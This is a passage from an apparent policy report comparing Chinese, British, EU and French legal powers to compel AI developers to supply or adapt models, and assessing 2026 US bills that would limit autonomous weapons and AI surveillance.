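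Two other clauses in the draft are more relevant to a developer with red lines. Officials can fine an enterprise that refuses a military purchase, or whose goods or services do not meet the purchase requirements, and can force it to perform. A model that declined to help with targeting might not meet those requirements. The state can also requisition civilian resources and have them modified to military specifications. The draft defines those resources as facilities, equipment, premises and other goods, so it is unclear, as it is under the American Act, whether a hosted model counts.

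China could also mobilise the engineers. Men aged 18 to 60 and women aged 18 to 55 owe "national defence service", which includes supporting military operations, and the age limits do not apply to people with special technical skills. A Chinese developer might therefore be unable to excuse noncompliance by saying that its engineers had resigned, as an American developer could.

The state must return requisitioned property after use and pay fair compensation for direct losses. The adopted version also allows expropriation, which in Chinese law means taking ownership permanently. The National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on National Defense* (2020) already let the state "expropriate or requisition" property for mobilisation, although analysts called the new provision an expansion. According to Datenna's *What to know about China's 2026 National Defense Mobilization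 Law* (2026), special measures must now also meet a test of "necessity, reasonableness, and timeliness".

In principle, a company can sue over a requisition or the compensation for it. But a court would not review the decision to mobilise, because China's Administrative Litigation Law bars suits over acts of state in defence and foreign affairs. Domino Theory's *New Law Prepares Chinese Society for Wartime Crisis* says the courts are not meaningfully independent of the Communist Party, and reports that the state-backed Global Times dismissed criticism of the new law as hype about a "China threat".

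Legal authority does not guarantee that mobilisation would work. Domino Theory cites Chinese research that found China's drone industry, with roughly 70% of the world's production capacity, could meet only 60% of wartime needs, mostly because civilian firms are hard to organise for military work.

### Britain's secret notices

The UK's *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* lets the home secretary serve technical capability notices on telecommunications operators. A notice requires a company to maintain the ability to help with warrants, for example by removing encryption it has applied. It can impose only the kinds of obligation listed in regulations, but it can apply to companies abroad. A notice could require an AI developer to keep customers' conversations readable for investigators, but it would not entitle an intelligence agency to use the developer's model to analyse data the agency already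 holds.

A national security notice might compel a company to provide an AI service to an intelligence agency. Section 252 of the Act lets the minister order any steps she considers necessary for national security, including providing services that help an intelligence service work "more securely or more effectively". A model that summarises intercepted messages for GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, fits that description well. The wording may also be broad enough to cover adapting a model. But British courts are reluctant to read general words as permission to override fundamental rights, and a company could argue that compelled retraining needs clearer authority.

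The notice can go only to a telecommunications operator in the United Kingdom. The term covers anyone whose service helps people create, manage or store communications sent over a network, and a communication can pass "between a person and a thing". A company that hosts a chatbot in Britain is probably an operator, but one that only trains models and delivers copies to customers probably is not.

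These notices have stronger safeguards than American rated orders. The minister must first consult the company and consider cost and technical feasibility. A judicial commissioner, who is a serving or former senior judge, must then approve the notice as necessary and proportionate, applying judicial review standards. The government must pay part of the company's costs. A notice expires after two years unless the minister renews it with a commissioner's approval. The main purpose of a national security notice cannot be something that would require a warrant.

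A company that objects can refer the notice back to the minister, and it does not have to comply with the disputed part during the review. A technical board and a commissioner report on cost and proportionality, and the minister needs the investigatory powers commissioner's approval to keep the notice. The company can also complain to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears cases about surveillance powers. If it still refuses to comply, the government can seek an injunction.

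A notice to supply a model for mass analysis of purchased data would have to be proportionate, and the minister and the commissioner would decide whether it was. None of these officials checks a proposed use against a list.

The company also needs the minister's permission to disclose that a notice exists. A British developer would break the law if it publicly explained its refusal, as Anthropic did in February 2026, so customers, employees and legislators might never learn of the dispute.

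### The Apple notice

One notice became public through a leak. In January 2025 the Home Office ordered Apple to provide access, under warrant, to the encrypted iCloud data of users worldwide. The order covered Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting under which only the user holds the keys. Apple withdrew the setting from Britain in February and said it would never build a backdoor.

Apple then went to the tribunal. The government wanted the whole case kept secret, including the identities of the two sides, but the judges refused in April 2025, according to Computer Weekly's *Court rejects Home Office bid for blanket secrecy in hearings*. President Trump described the order as "something that you hear about with China". The Home Office reportedly replaced it with one limited to British users. In October 2025 the tribunal dismissed Apple's case with both sides' agreement because circumstances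 had changed, according to Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor*.

By August 2026 Apple had filed a second complaint. According to Liberty (2026), a civil-liberties group with its own case against the notices, the tribunal scheduled a September hearing on how to manage the claims. The tribunal has also ordered the government to confirm that it served the original notice, though it does not have to disclose every detail. Nearly two years after the first notice, the tribunal has not decided whether the power behind it is lawful. TechRadar expects a final hearing in 2027 (*'A victory for privacy:' UK forced to confirm Apple’s encryption backdoor order*).

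Apple protected its principle by giving up a product in one country. An AI developer could do the same, but its British customers would lose the product. The Act now makes such a withdrawal harder. A company that asks for a review may not make changes that would reduce its ability to help the authorities until the review ends. The government can also require a company that has assisted before to warn it of such changes in advance. Diplomatic pressure seems to have narrowed the notice before any judge did. A British developer without a powerful foreign government behind it could not count on the same help.

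### British emergency regulations

Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 gives ministers a much broader power. They can make emergency regulations if an event threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or if war or terrorism threatens serious damage to the country's security. The need must be urgent and existing law must be too slow or inadequate. The regulations can do almost anything an Act of Parliament could do, including requisitioning property "with or without compensation". Ministers could name AI models in the regulations, which would largely avoid the difficult question under the Defense Production Act of whether a model counts as a material.

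Regulations made under this power lapse after 30 days, or within seven days of reaching Parliament unless both Houses approve them, though ministers can make new ones. They must be proportionate, and courts can strike them down. They cannot amend the Human Rights Act, require military service or ban strikes, so engineers who objected to retraining a model could still take industrial action. Governments have been wary of this power. Even during the Covid-19 pandemic, they passed separate legislation instead of using it.

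### The European Union asks, and France can order

The EU's Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act, which has applied since 29 May 2026, uses terms similar to those of the American priorities authority but is weaker. The Council, which represents member states' governments, must first declare an emergency that severely disrupts the single market. The European Commission can then send companies "priority-rated requests" for crisis-relevant goods. A company can decline, and must put the order first only if it accepts. The Act was a response to the shortages and closed borders of the pandemic. It excludes defence products and leaves national security to member states, so it would be poorly suited to obtaining a language model for an army.

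The power to compel therefore lies with the member states. France has one of the broadest versions. Under a 2023 law that rewrote the requisition rules in its Defence Code, the government can requisition any person, company, good or service needed to meet a present or foreseeable threat. The threat can concern the nation's essential activities, the protection of the population, the country's territory or institutions, or its defence commitments to allies. The cabinet normally has to approve the requisition decree, but in an emergency the prime minister can act alone to protect national defence.

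Because the French text covers services and people, the government could requisition a hosted model and the engineers who run it. It could order Mistral, the Paris developer, to give it access to a model that Mistral keeps private, but it wouldn't need an order to use models whose weights Mistral has published. It is less certain that the government could compel retraining, since a requisition usually takes what someone already has or does, but a company that adapts models for customers already provides that service.

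Requisitions must be strictly proportionate and end when no longer needed, and the state must pay for them. Refusing one is an offence. A company can challenge the decree before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, and an urgent procedure allows a judge to rule within 48 hours if the order seriously and obviously violates a fundamental freedom. The French state has used requisition in other fields, taking over stocks of face masks in 2020 and ordering refinery staff back to work during strikes in 2022, in both cases under different statutes.

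France is also the only one of the three countries where listed AI red lines could bind the state after it had compelled a developer. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act would still prohibit the French police from using a requisitioned model for social scoring, but the Act excludes AI used exclusively for defence, so the prohibition would not apply to a model requisitioned only for that purpose.

### The powers compared

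| Power | What triggers it | Could it make a developer supply or adapt a model? | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| China: intelligence law | A lawful intelligence task | Probably, as "assistance" | Nobody outside the state, in practice |
| China: mobilisation law | A threat, including to "development interests" | Yes for software that military producers need; unclear for requisition | The legislature's standing committee; courts only on requisition and compensation |
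| UK: national security notice | The minister's judgement that it is necessary and proportionate | Probably supply; adaptation is untested | A judicial commissioner, then the tribunal |
| UK: technical capability notice | The need to keep warrants workable | No, but it can change how the product handles data | The same |
| UK: emergency regulations | An urgent and serious emergency | Yes, if the regulations provide for it | Parliament within days, and the courts |
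| EU: priority requests | An emergency declared by the Council | Only if the developer accepts | The developer, by declining |
| France: requisition | A present or foreseeable threat | Supply, yes; adaptation, arguably | The Conseil d'État |

On paper, the Chinese intelligence law and the British national security notice are similar. Each lets officials demand help for intelligence agencies in peacetime and forbids the recipient to talk about it. Britain differs in having commissioners who can reject a notice before the company receives the final version, and a tribunal that has already ruled against the government on secrecy. It is hard to judge how much protection the commissioners' approval provides, because outsiders do not see the notices they approve or reject.

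### Policies that the powers leave out

Each government has publicly accepted some limit on military AI. Britain's Ministry of Defence promised in 2022 "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. In 2019 the French defence minister, Florence Parly, said that France would not leave the decision to kill to a fully autonomous machine. China told the UN in 2018 that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but defined them so narrowly that few real systems would qualify. For example, a weapon had to be impossible to stop once started. In 2024 Xi Jinping also agreed with President Biden that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

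The compulsory powers do not refer to any of these commitments, and Chinese law on AI in general does not fill the gap. Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law, as amended from January 2026, calls for better ethical norms and safety supervision for AI, according to the Chinese news site Huanqiu (2026), but the provision does not prohibit any specific use of AI.

A British developer ordered to help with an autonomous weapon could cite the ministry's policy as evidence that the order was disproportionate, and a French developer could try a similar argument before the Conseil d'État. Both would be asking a judge to give weight to a policy that the government can change. The French developer might do better by citing the laws of war, which bind the state whatever its policy. A Chinese developer could make the same legal argument, but only to the officials who had issued the order.

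## How could a red line be defined in law, and who should define it?

A government can replace its own policy on military AI at any time, so people who want a lasting limit usually want a legislature to write it. In 2026 members of Congress introduced at least six bills to limit how the Pentagon uses AI, and none has become law. The bills cover similar uses, but small differences in wording determine whether they would stop anything the Pentagon might want to do.

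### What a definition has to settle

Anyone drafting a red line has to settle six things:

- the actor: which bodies the rule binds, and whether it also binds their contractors
- the act: whether "surveillance", for example, means buying data, matching it to names, scoring people or keeping the scores
- the threshold: how much is too much, which might be a number of people, a level of risk or a degree of human involvement
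- the exceptions
- the judge: who decides whether a use crosses the line, and whether they decide beforehand
- the remedy: what happens to someone who crosses the line, and who can complain

The EU's rule on live face recognition covers all six, from the police forces it binds to the fines for a breach.

Anthropic's two limits named the prohibited acts but left most other details open. Parties to a contract can settle those details as they go if they trust each other. If a statute on military AI left such gaps, the Pentagon's own lawyers would usually be the first to fill them.

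### Human control of weapons

Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* on 17 March, eight days after Anthropic sued. Four more Senate bills, all from Democrats, followed within three months. They were Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*; Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*; Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, on which he worked with Representative Suhas Subramanyam; and Chris Coons and Jack Reed's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*. In July, Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Tom Barrett introduced the *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act* (2026) in the House.

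| Bill | What it requires of people when an autonomous weapon uses force | Way around the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Slotkin | "Appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision" | A one-year waiver from the defence secretary, which he can renew |
| Coons–Reed | "Appropriate levels of human judgment", monitoring and a way to shut the weapon off | Ten exceptions, including some unmonitored weapons |
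| Kelly–Subramanyam | "Ultimate human responsibility" | Supervision and shut-off only "when appropriate given system design" |
| Schiff | A designated commander with "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control" | One commander can answer for a whole "class of engagements" |
| Gillibrand | Selecting each target or specific group, outside listed defensive and non-lethal uses | A joint resolution of Congress that names the weapon |
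| Beyer–Barrett–Jacobs | "Human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" | Missile defence is exempt |

Slotkin, Coons and Reed all took the word "appropriate" from Directive 3000.09, but only the Coons–Reed bill tries to define it. The bill sorts weapons into Level 1, for those that pose little or no risk to life if they fail, and Level 2, for those that pose a moderate to high risk. It calls these levels of human judgment, but they are levels of risk, and it does not specify what a person must do differently with a Level 2 weapon. It also assigns the main review to one official, the under secretary for research and engineering (currently Emil Michael), whereas the directive requires three officials to agree.

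One of the ten exceptions in the Coons–Reed bill covers weapons that nobody continuously monitors. The secretary must find such a weapon safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives and notify the congressional defence committees, any one of which can block it by objecting within 30 days. This committee veto may be unconstitutional. In INS v. Chadha (1983) the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot overrule the executive by a vote of one chamber, and courts have applied the same reasoning to committees.

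Kelly's bill is clearer about what people should be able to do. Under it, ultimate human responsibility means that a commander or operator can understand the setting in which the weapon operates, supervise and stop the weapon, and make sure it complies with the law. But the words "when appropriate given system design" weaken much of this. A drone built to hunt without a radio link could meet the requirement because its design makes supervision impossible. The bill's best safeguard would require the Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation to certify any weapon that attacks unsupervised, after an independent team has tried to jam and deceive it. The administration's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association.

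Schiff's bill focuses on accountability for attacks, which would fall on the highest-ranking officer with authority over the weapon, however much the AI contributed to choosing the target. An uncrewed weapon that lost contact with its operator could attack only what the operator had already selected. But the operator can apparently select a type of target, so a loitering munition sent to find one model of rocket launcher could keep searching for that model after losing contact.

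Gillibrand's bill would reverse the default, so that the Pentagon could not "develop, procure, field, or employ" an autonomous weapon unless it fell within a listed exception, such as supervised defence of a crewed ship against missiles. For any other autonomous weapon, Congress would have to pass a joint resolution naming the weapon and its mission, and the authorisation would expire after three years. Unlike the committee objection, a joint resolution raises no problem under Chadha, because both chambers vote on it and the president can sign or veto it.

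The House bill's main rule is weak because the word "or" would let oversight alone satisfy it. But Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports that commanders would also have to check AI-generated targets against a non-AI source for the first five years. An officer who approved a computer's target list in a few seconds, as Directive 3000.09 allows, would break this second rule.

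The bills' nuclear clauses forbid different things. Slotkin's bans using AI for "the execution of launching or detonating" a weapon, which might let a model recommend a launch that a person then carried out. The Coons–Reed clause bans using AI for the "decision to initiate the launch", which might let a model carry out a launch that a person had decided on. Gillibrand's covers both execution and the selection of nuclear targets. None of the three clearly covers early warning, where a mistaken assessment could push a president towards launching.

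### Surveillance

Three of the Senate bills contain these limits on using AI to watch people in the United States:

| Bill | Forbidden act | People protected | What makes it permissible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slotkin | Monitoring, tracking, profiling or targeting | Anyone in the country | An "individualized, articulable legal basis" |
| Coons–Reed | The same, and unconstitutional collection, querying or analysis | Anyone reasonably believed to be in the country | A warrant, or compliance with "applicable provisions of law" |
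| Gillibrand | Six purposes, including matching identities across datasets, mapping routines and assigning risk scores | US persons in the country | Consent, defence of military networks, or a specific and credible threat |

Slotkin's bill would forbid the Pentagon unit in the earlier example from scoring a million residents to find foreign agents, because the unit would have no reason to suspect most of them individually. Buying the data from a broker would not exempt the unit, since the ban applies "regardless of the origin of the data used". The ban also has no qualifier like "intentionally", a word that weakens the equivalent clause in OpenAI's contract. The ban would go further than existing constitutional protections, since agencies generally regard buying such data without a warrant as lawful. A summary from the Office of Sen. Elissa Slotkin, *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026), describes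 it only as reinforcing those protections.

Gillibrand's bill would probably forbid the project too, and more precisely, because it explicitly lists risk scores. The unit might claim the exception for counterintelligence, but a search for unknown spies among a million people is hard to describe as a response to a "specific, credible, and articulable threat". The bill covers only US persons, so it would not protect a foreign student in the city.

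The Coons–Reed clause starts out as the strictest because it requires a warrant based on probable cause, but it ends by exempting "activities conducted in accordance with applicable provisions of law". If buying and analysing the data is lawful today, the exemption allows it, and the clause forbids little that was not already illegal. It would then change almost nothing for a supplier that had agreed to "any lawful use".

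Slotkin's clause has the opposite weakness. It contains no exceptions, so the Pentagon might break it by using AI to watch cameras along a base's fence or to search drone footage for flood survivors. Both involve monitoring people without a reason specific to each person.

A better clause could combine the bills. It might forbid federal agencies, and contractors working for them, from using AI to identify, track or score more than 1,000 people in the country, whatever the source of the data. The Justice Department's rule on sales to China uses the same threshold for location data. Exceptions could cover consent, network defence and rescue, and a judge could decide beforehand whether one applied. An agency that broke the rule would have to delete the scores and pay a fixed sum to each person. Officials could try to evade the threshold by splitting a project into batches of 999, so the rule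 would have to count related projects together. The consent exception would let the government keep vetting employees with security clearances, who agree to it when they apply.

### Which bill would have settled the Pentagon dispute?

A statute could have ended the dispute by outlawing both uses Anthropic refused. Anthropic could then have signed "any lawful use" without giving up its limits, and Hegseth could have kept his principle that only the law restrains the department. Slotkin has made a similar argument, according to BGR's *This New AI Bill Would Do More Than Just Ban Surveilling Americans*. The Pentagon answered in the same article that its guidelines already prohibit mass surveillance with AI and letting AI decide to kill on its own. If so, a law with the same prohibitions would take away little more than the Pentagon's freedom to change those guidelines.

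Only Gillibrand's bill would have come close to securing both limits. It would ban a drone swarm that chose its own targets with nobody able to stop it, and the mass scoring of Americans. It would also go well beyond what Anthropic asked for, since Anthropic did not object to supervised weapons in general. The Pentagon would probably have found the bill worse than the contract it rejected, because the bill would apply to every supplier's model.

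Slotkin's bill would have settled the surveillance limit but only part of the argument over weapons. The department could still have argued that the "appropriate" level of supervision for some weapons was none. Her waiver does address Anthropic's main objection, which was reliability. The secretary would have to certify that the weapon was no more likely than trained human operators to produce a result the commander did not intend. This is a measurable standard, which Anthropic's contract lacked. The comparison would be hard to make because the military would need good records of human error under similar conditions. Even with an equal error rate, the weapons could be more dangerous than human operators, since fifty drones running the same model may all make the same mistake at once.

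The Kelly bill does not cover surveillance, and the Coons–Reed bill would have let the Pentagon decide what is "appropriate" and what is lawful. Neither would have given Anthropic much reason to drop its own terms. Schiff's rules on command and lost communications would have helped with weapons.

The Slotkin, Coons–Reed, Kelly and Gillibrand bills rely mainly on reviews, certifications and reports to Congress for enforcement. None sets a penalty, gives people under surveillance a right to sue, or protects a supplier that stops service because it believes the Pentagon has broken the law. H.R. 7688, which would amend the Defense Production Act, does not protect such suppliers either. Representative Valerie Foushee instead filed an amendment to the House defence bill to bar the Pentagon from spending money on certain uses. Officials who break such a spending ban can face discipline and, in wilful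 cases, prosecution. However, her surveillance ban covered only activities that would require a warrant under the Fourth Amendment, which in the government's view excludes purchased data.

### What survived in the defence bill

So far, nothing has become law. The main legislative vehicle is the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for 2027. In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) call the annual act one of the few bills that Congress must pass every year. They note that the 2026 version had nearly two dozen provisions on AI, many of them meant to speed up adoption.

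The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft in June and approved it 18–9. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft largely follows the Coons–Reed bill and takes substantial parts from Kelly's. It requires both "appropriate levels of human judgment" and "ultimate human responsibility", and specifies that the second includes supervision, a way to stop the weapon, manual control as a fallback and records of how the weapon chose its targets. It bans AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", but not for choosing nuclear targets. It would also create a central record of failures and near misses.

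The draft's surveillance provision is harder to judge. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes a ban on using AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States. That overstates the ban if the committee kept the Coons–Reed exemption for lawful activities. It probably did, since the Arms Control Association found the draft less specific on surveillance than the other Democratic senators' proposals.

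The Republican majority accepted these provisions into the draft's base text. Slotkin, who expected the base text to include her own bill, told NOTUS that this meant both parties agreed (*Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use of AI*), but they had agreed on the weaker wording. Kelly's provision would also limit what the department could do in carrying out President Trump's order to revise Directive 3000.09, as O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) explain in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*. Kelly nonetheless voted against the whole bill because of its cost and because Trump had gone to war with Iran without Congress.

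The House passed its version by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July. It would direct the Pentagon to update its policy, and the House committee's text would extend the limits to mission planning and target selection, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The Senate has not debated its draft because a motion to take it up failed on 14 July. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reported on 17 November that staff from the two committees had been negotiating a compromise. Congress had not passed a final bill by 5 December. Negotiators could keep the Senate's prohibitions, adopt only the House's instruction to revise the policy, or drop both.

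If they do not finish by 3 January, both bills expire and the new Congress starts over with Democrats in charge of both chambers. Reed would then be in line to chair the Armed Services Committee. He could bring back his own language or, with less need for Republican votes in committee, move closer to Slotkin's or Gillibrand's.

### Definitions that catch too much

Gillibrand's bill defines an autonomous weapon by what it does, whether or not it uses AI, and has no exception for mines. A sea mine that recognises a submarine and launches a torpedo at it would seem to need an act of Congress. A supervised system that defends an uncrewed ship would seem to need one too, although Directive 3000.09 exempts such systems from senior review. Congress could add exceptions for these weapons, but each exception would give the Pentagon another category it could fit a new weapon into.

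The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. It would outlaw superintelligent AI (roughly, AI that far exceeds human abilities) as well as systems with listed "precursor" traits. The magazine Reason argued in November that the ban would criminalise AI that people already use.

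The bill includes precursors because a ban that applied only once someone had built a superintelligence might come too late. But abilities develop gradually, and an early sign of danger may also be a selling point of an ordinary product. A workable list would need a threshold for each trait and a way to test for it. One defence of drawing the line early is that withdrawing some useful products by mistake may be better than missing the one system that nobody can control. Legislators who take that view should say so, because it means deliberately banning existing products.

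Casar has since called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes recursive self-improvement as AI systems helping to build new models "with little human involvement". A law using that phrase would need to set a threshold for "little", just as the weapons bills need one for "appropriate". Without one, a developer whose engineers read a tenth of the code that an AI writes would not know whether it was violating the ban.

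### Definitions that age

A precise definition is easier to enforce but goes out of date faster. A statute that named particular models, or set a limit on computing power, might miss a smaller model with the same abilities a year later. Slotkin's bill has a similar problem because it ties most uses of AI in autonomous weapons to the directive "dated January 25, 2023". This would prevent the Pentagon from weakening the rules by issuing a new directive, but also from relying on better rules until Congress amended the law.

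Drafters have tried several ways to keep the law current. The House bill's requirement for a non-AI check on targets would lapse after five years, and Gillibrand's authorisations after three. Slotkin's waiver depends on a comparison with human operators, so it would become easier to obtain as the technology improved. Foushee's amendment would make the defence secretary certify every year that the prohibitions still matched the risk, which leaves the department that is being restrained to judge whether it still needs to be. Expiry dates avoid that problem but require Congress to act in time, and in 2026 it let Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lapse.

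Vague wording such as "appropriate levels of human judgment" lasts longer because officials can apply it to weapons nobody has imagined yet, but it also lets them decide what it means. González, a critic quoted by Responsible Statecraft, called it "misleading" to suggest that the proposed legislation would "prohibit" the military's use of AI.

Precise rules are better suited to limits whose purpose does not depend on how well the technology works. A more accurate model makes mass surveillance more intrusive, so a ban on it has no reason to lapse as models improve. One objection to autonomous weapons is that they make mistakes, so a rule on them should probably include a test that a more reliable weapon could pass. People who object to machines killing at all would reject that test, however low the error rate.

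### Who should decide?

Alan Rozenshtein argues that Congress should set the limits on military AI. A statute binds every supplier and every later defence secretary, and under the Steel Seizure case a president's power is weakest when he acts against one. Elected legislators also debate it in public. Sen. Elissa Slotkin complains that Congress has been "behind" in setting limits (Office of Sen. Elissa Slotkin, *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use*, 2026). Congress's record since March supports her and is the best argument against relying on it. Nine months after the dispute became public, it has passed nothing on either red line, and the text most likely to pass leaves the hardest words undefined. In October the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging lawmakers to include robust limits in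 the NDAA.

The administration thinks elected officials should decide under existing law. They have the classified information, they answer for failed operations, and they can change a rule in days when an enemy does something new. But voters cannot hold officials to account for uses of AI they never learn about. The same department writes the policy, grants the waivers and judges compliance. A single memorandum in June almost certainly ended the Biden administration's entire list of forbidden uses for national-security agencies. Executive rules would be much easier to defend if the department published its revisions before they took effect. Schiff's bill would require 30 days' notice of changes to the department's ethical principles for AI.

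Suppliers know best how their models fail, and they can act before a legislature does. OpenAI obtained a ban on tracking Americans through purchased data within days, while Congress has still not passed one. The main objection to letting suppliers set red lines is that nobody elected them. A company could refuse a use that most voters support, and if one company insists on a limit, another can sell the Pentagon a model without it. After the D.C. Circuit's ruling, a supplier that demands limits also risks an official finding that it is a danger.

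Courts are independent of both the buyer and the seller, and they are good at applying a rule to particular facts. For example, a judge can approve surveillance of a named person before it starts. But courts are badly placed to write the rule, because a judge has to wait for someone with a right to sue, may never see the classified facts, and usually defers to the military about risk. Courts can also disagree, as they did over whether the government punished Anthropic for its speech, and they can take years to rule, as in Chatrie.

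These objections suggest dividing the work. Congress could name the forbidden acts and thresholds, the Pentagon could publish the technical tests, and judges could rule on domestic surveillance in advance. Suppliers could have a legal right to suspend service over a suspected breach and report it to an inspector general without first proving it. That would preserve some of the protection Anthropic wanted without giving a company the final say, since the inspector general or a court could order service to resume. The Pentagon would object that even a brief suspension could lead to deaths, so the right might have to exclude operations already under way.

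A national legislature cannot bind another country's army. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asked governments to agree on international limits by the end of 2026. Less than four weeks before that deadline, they do not appear to have done so. The UN's expert group on autonomous weapons has until late 2028 to develop a text.
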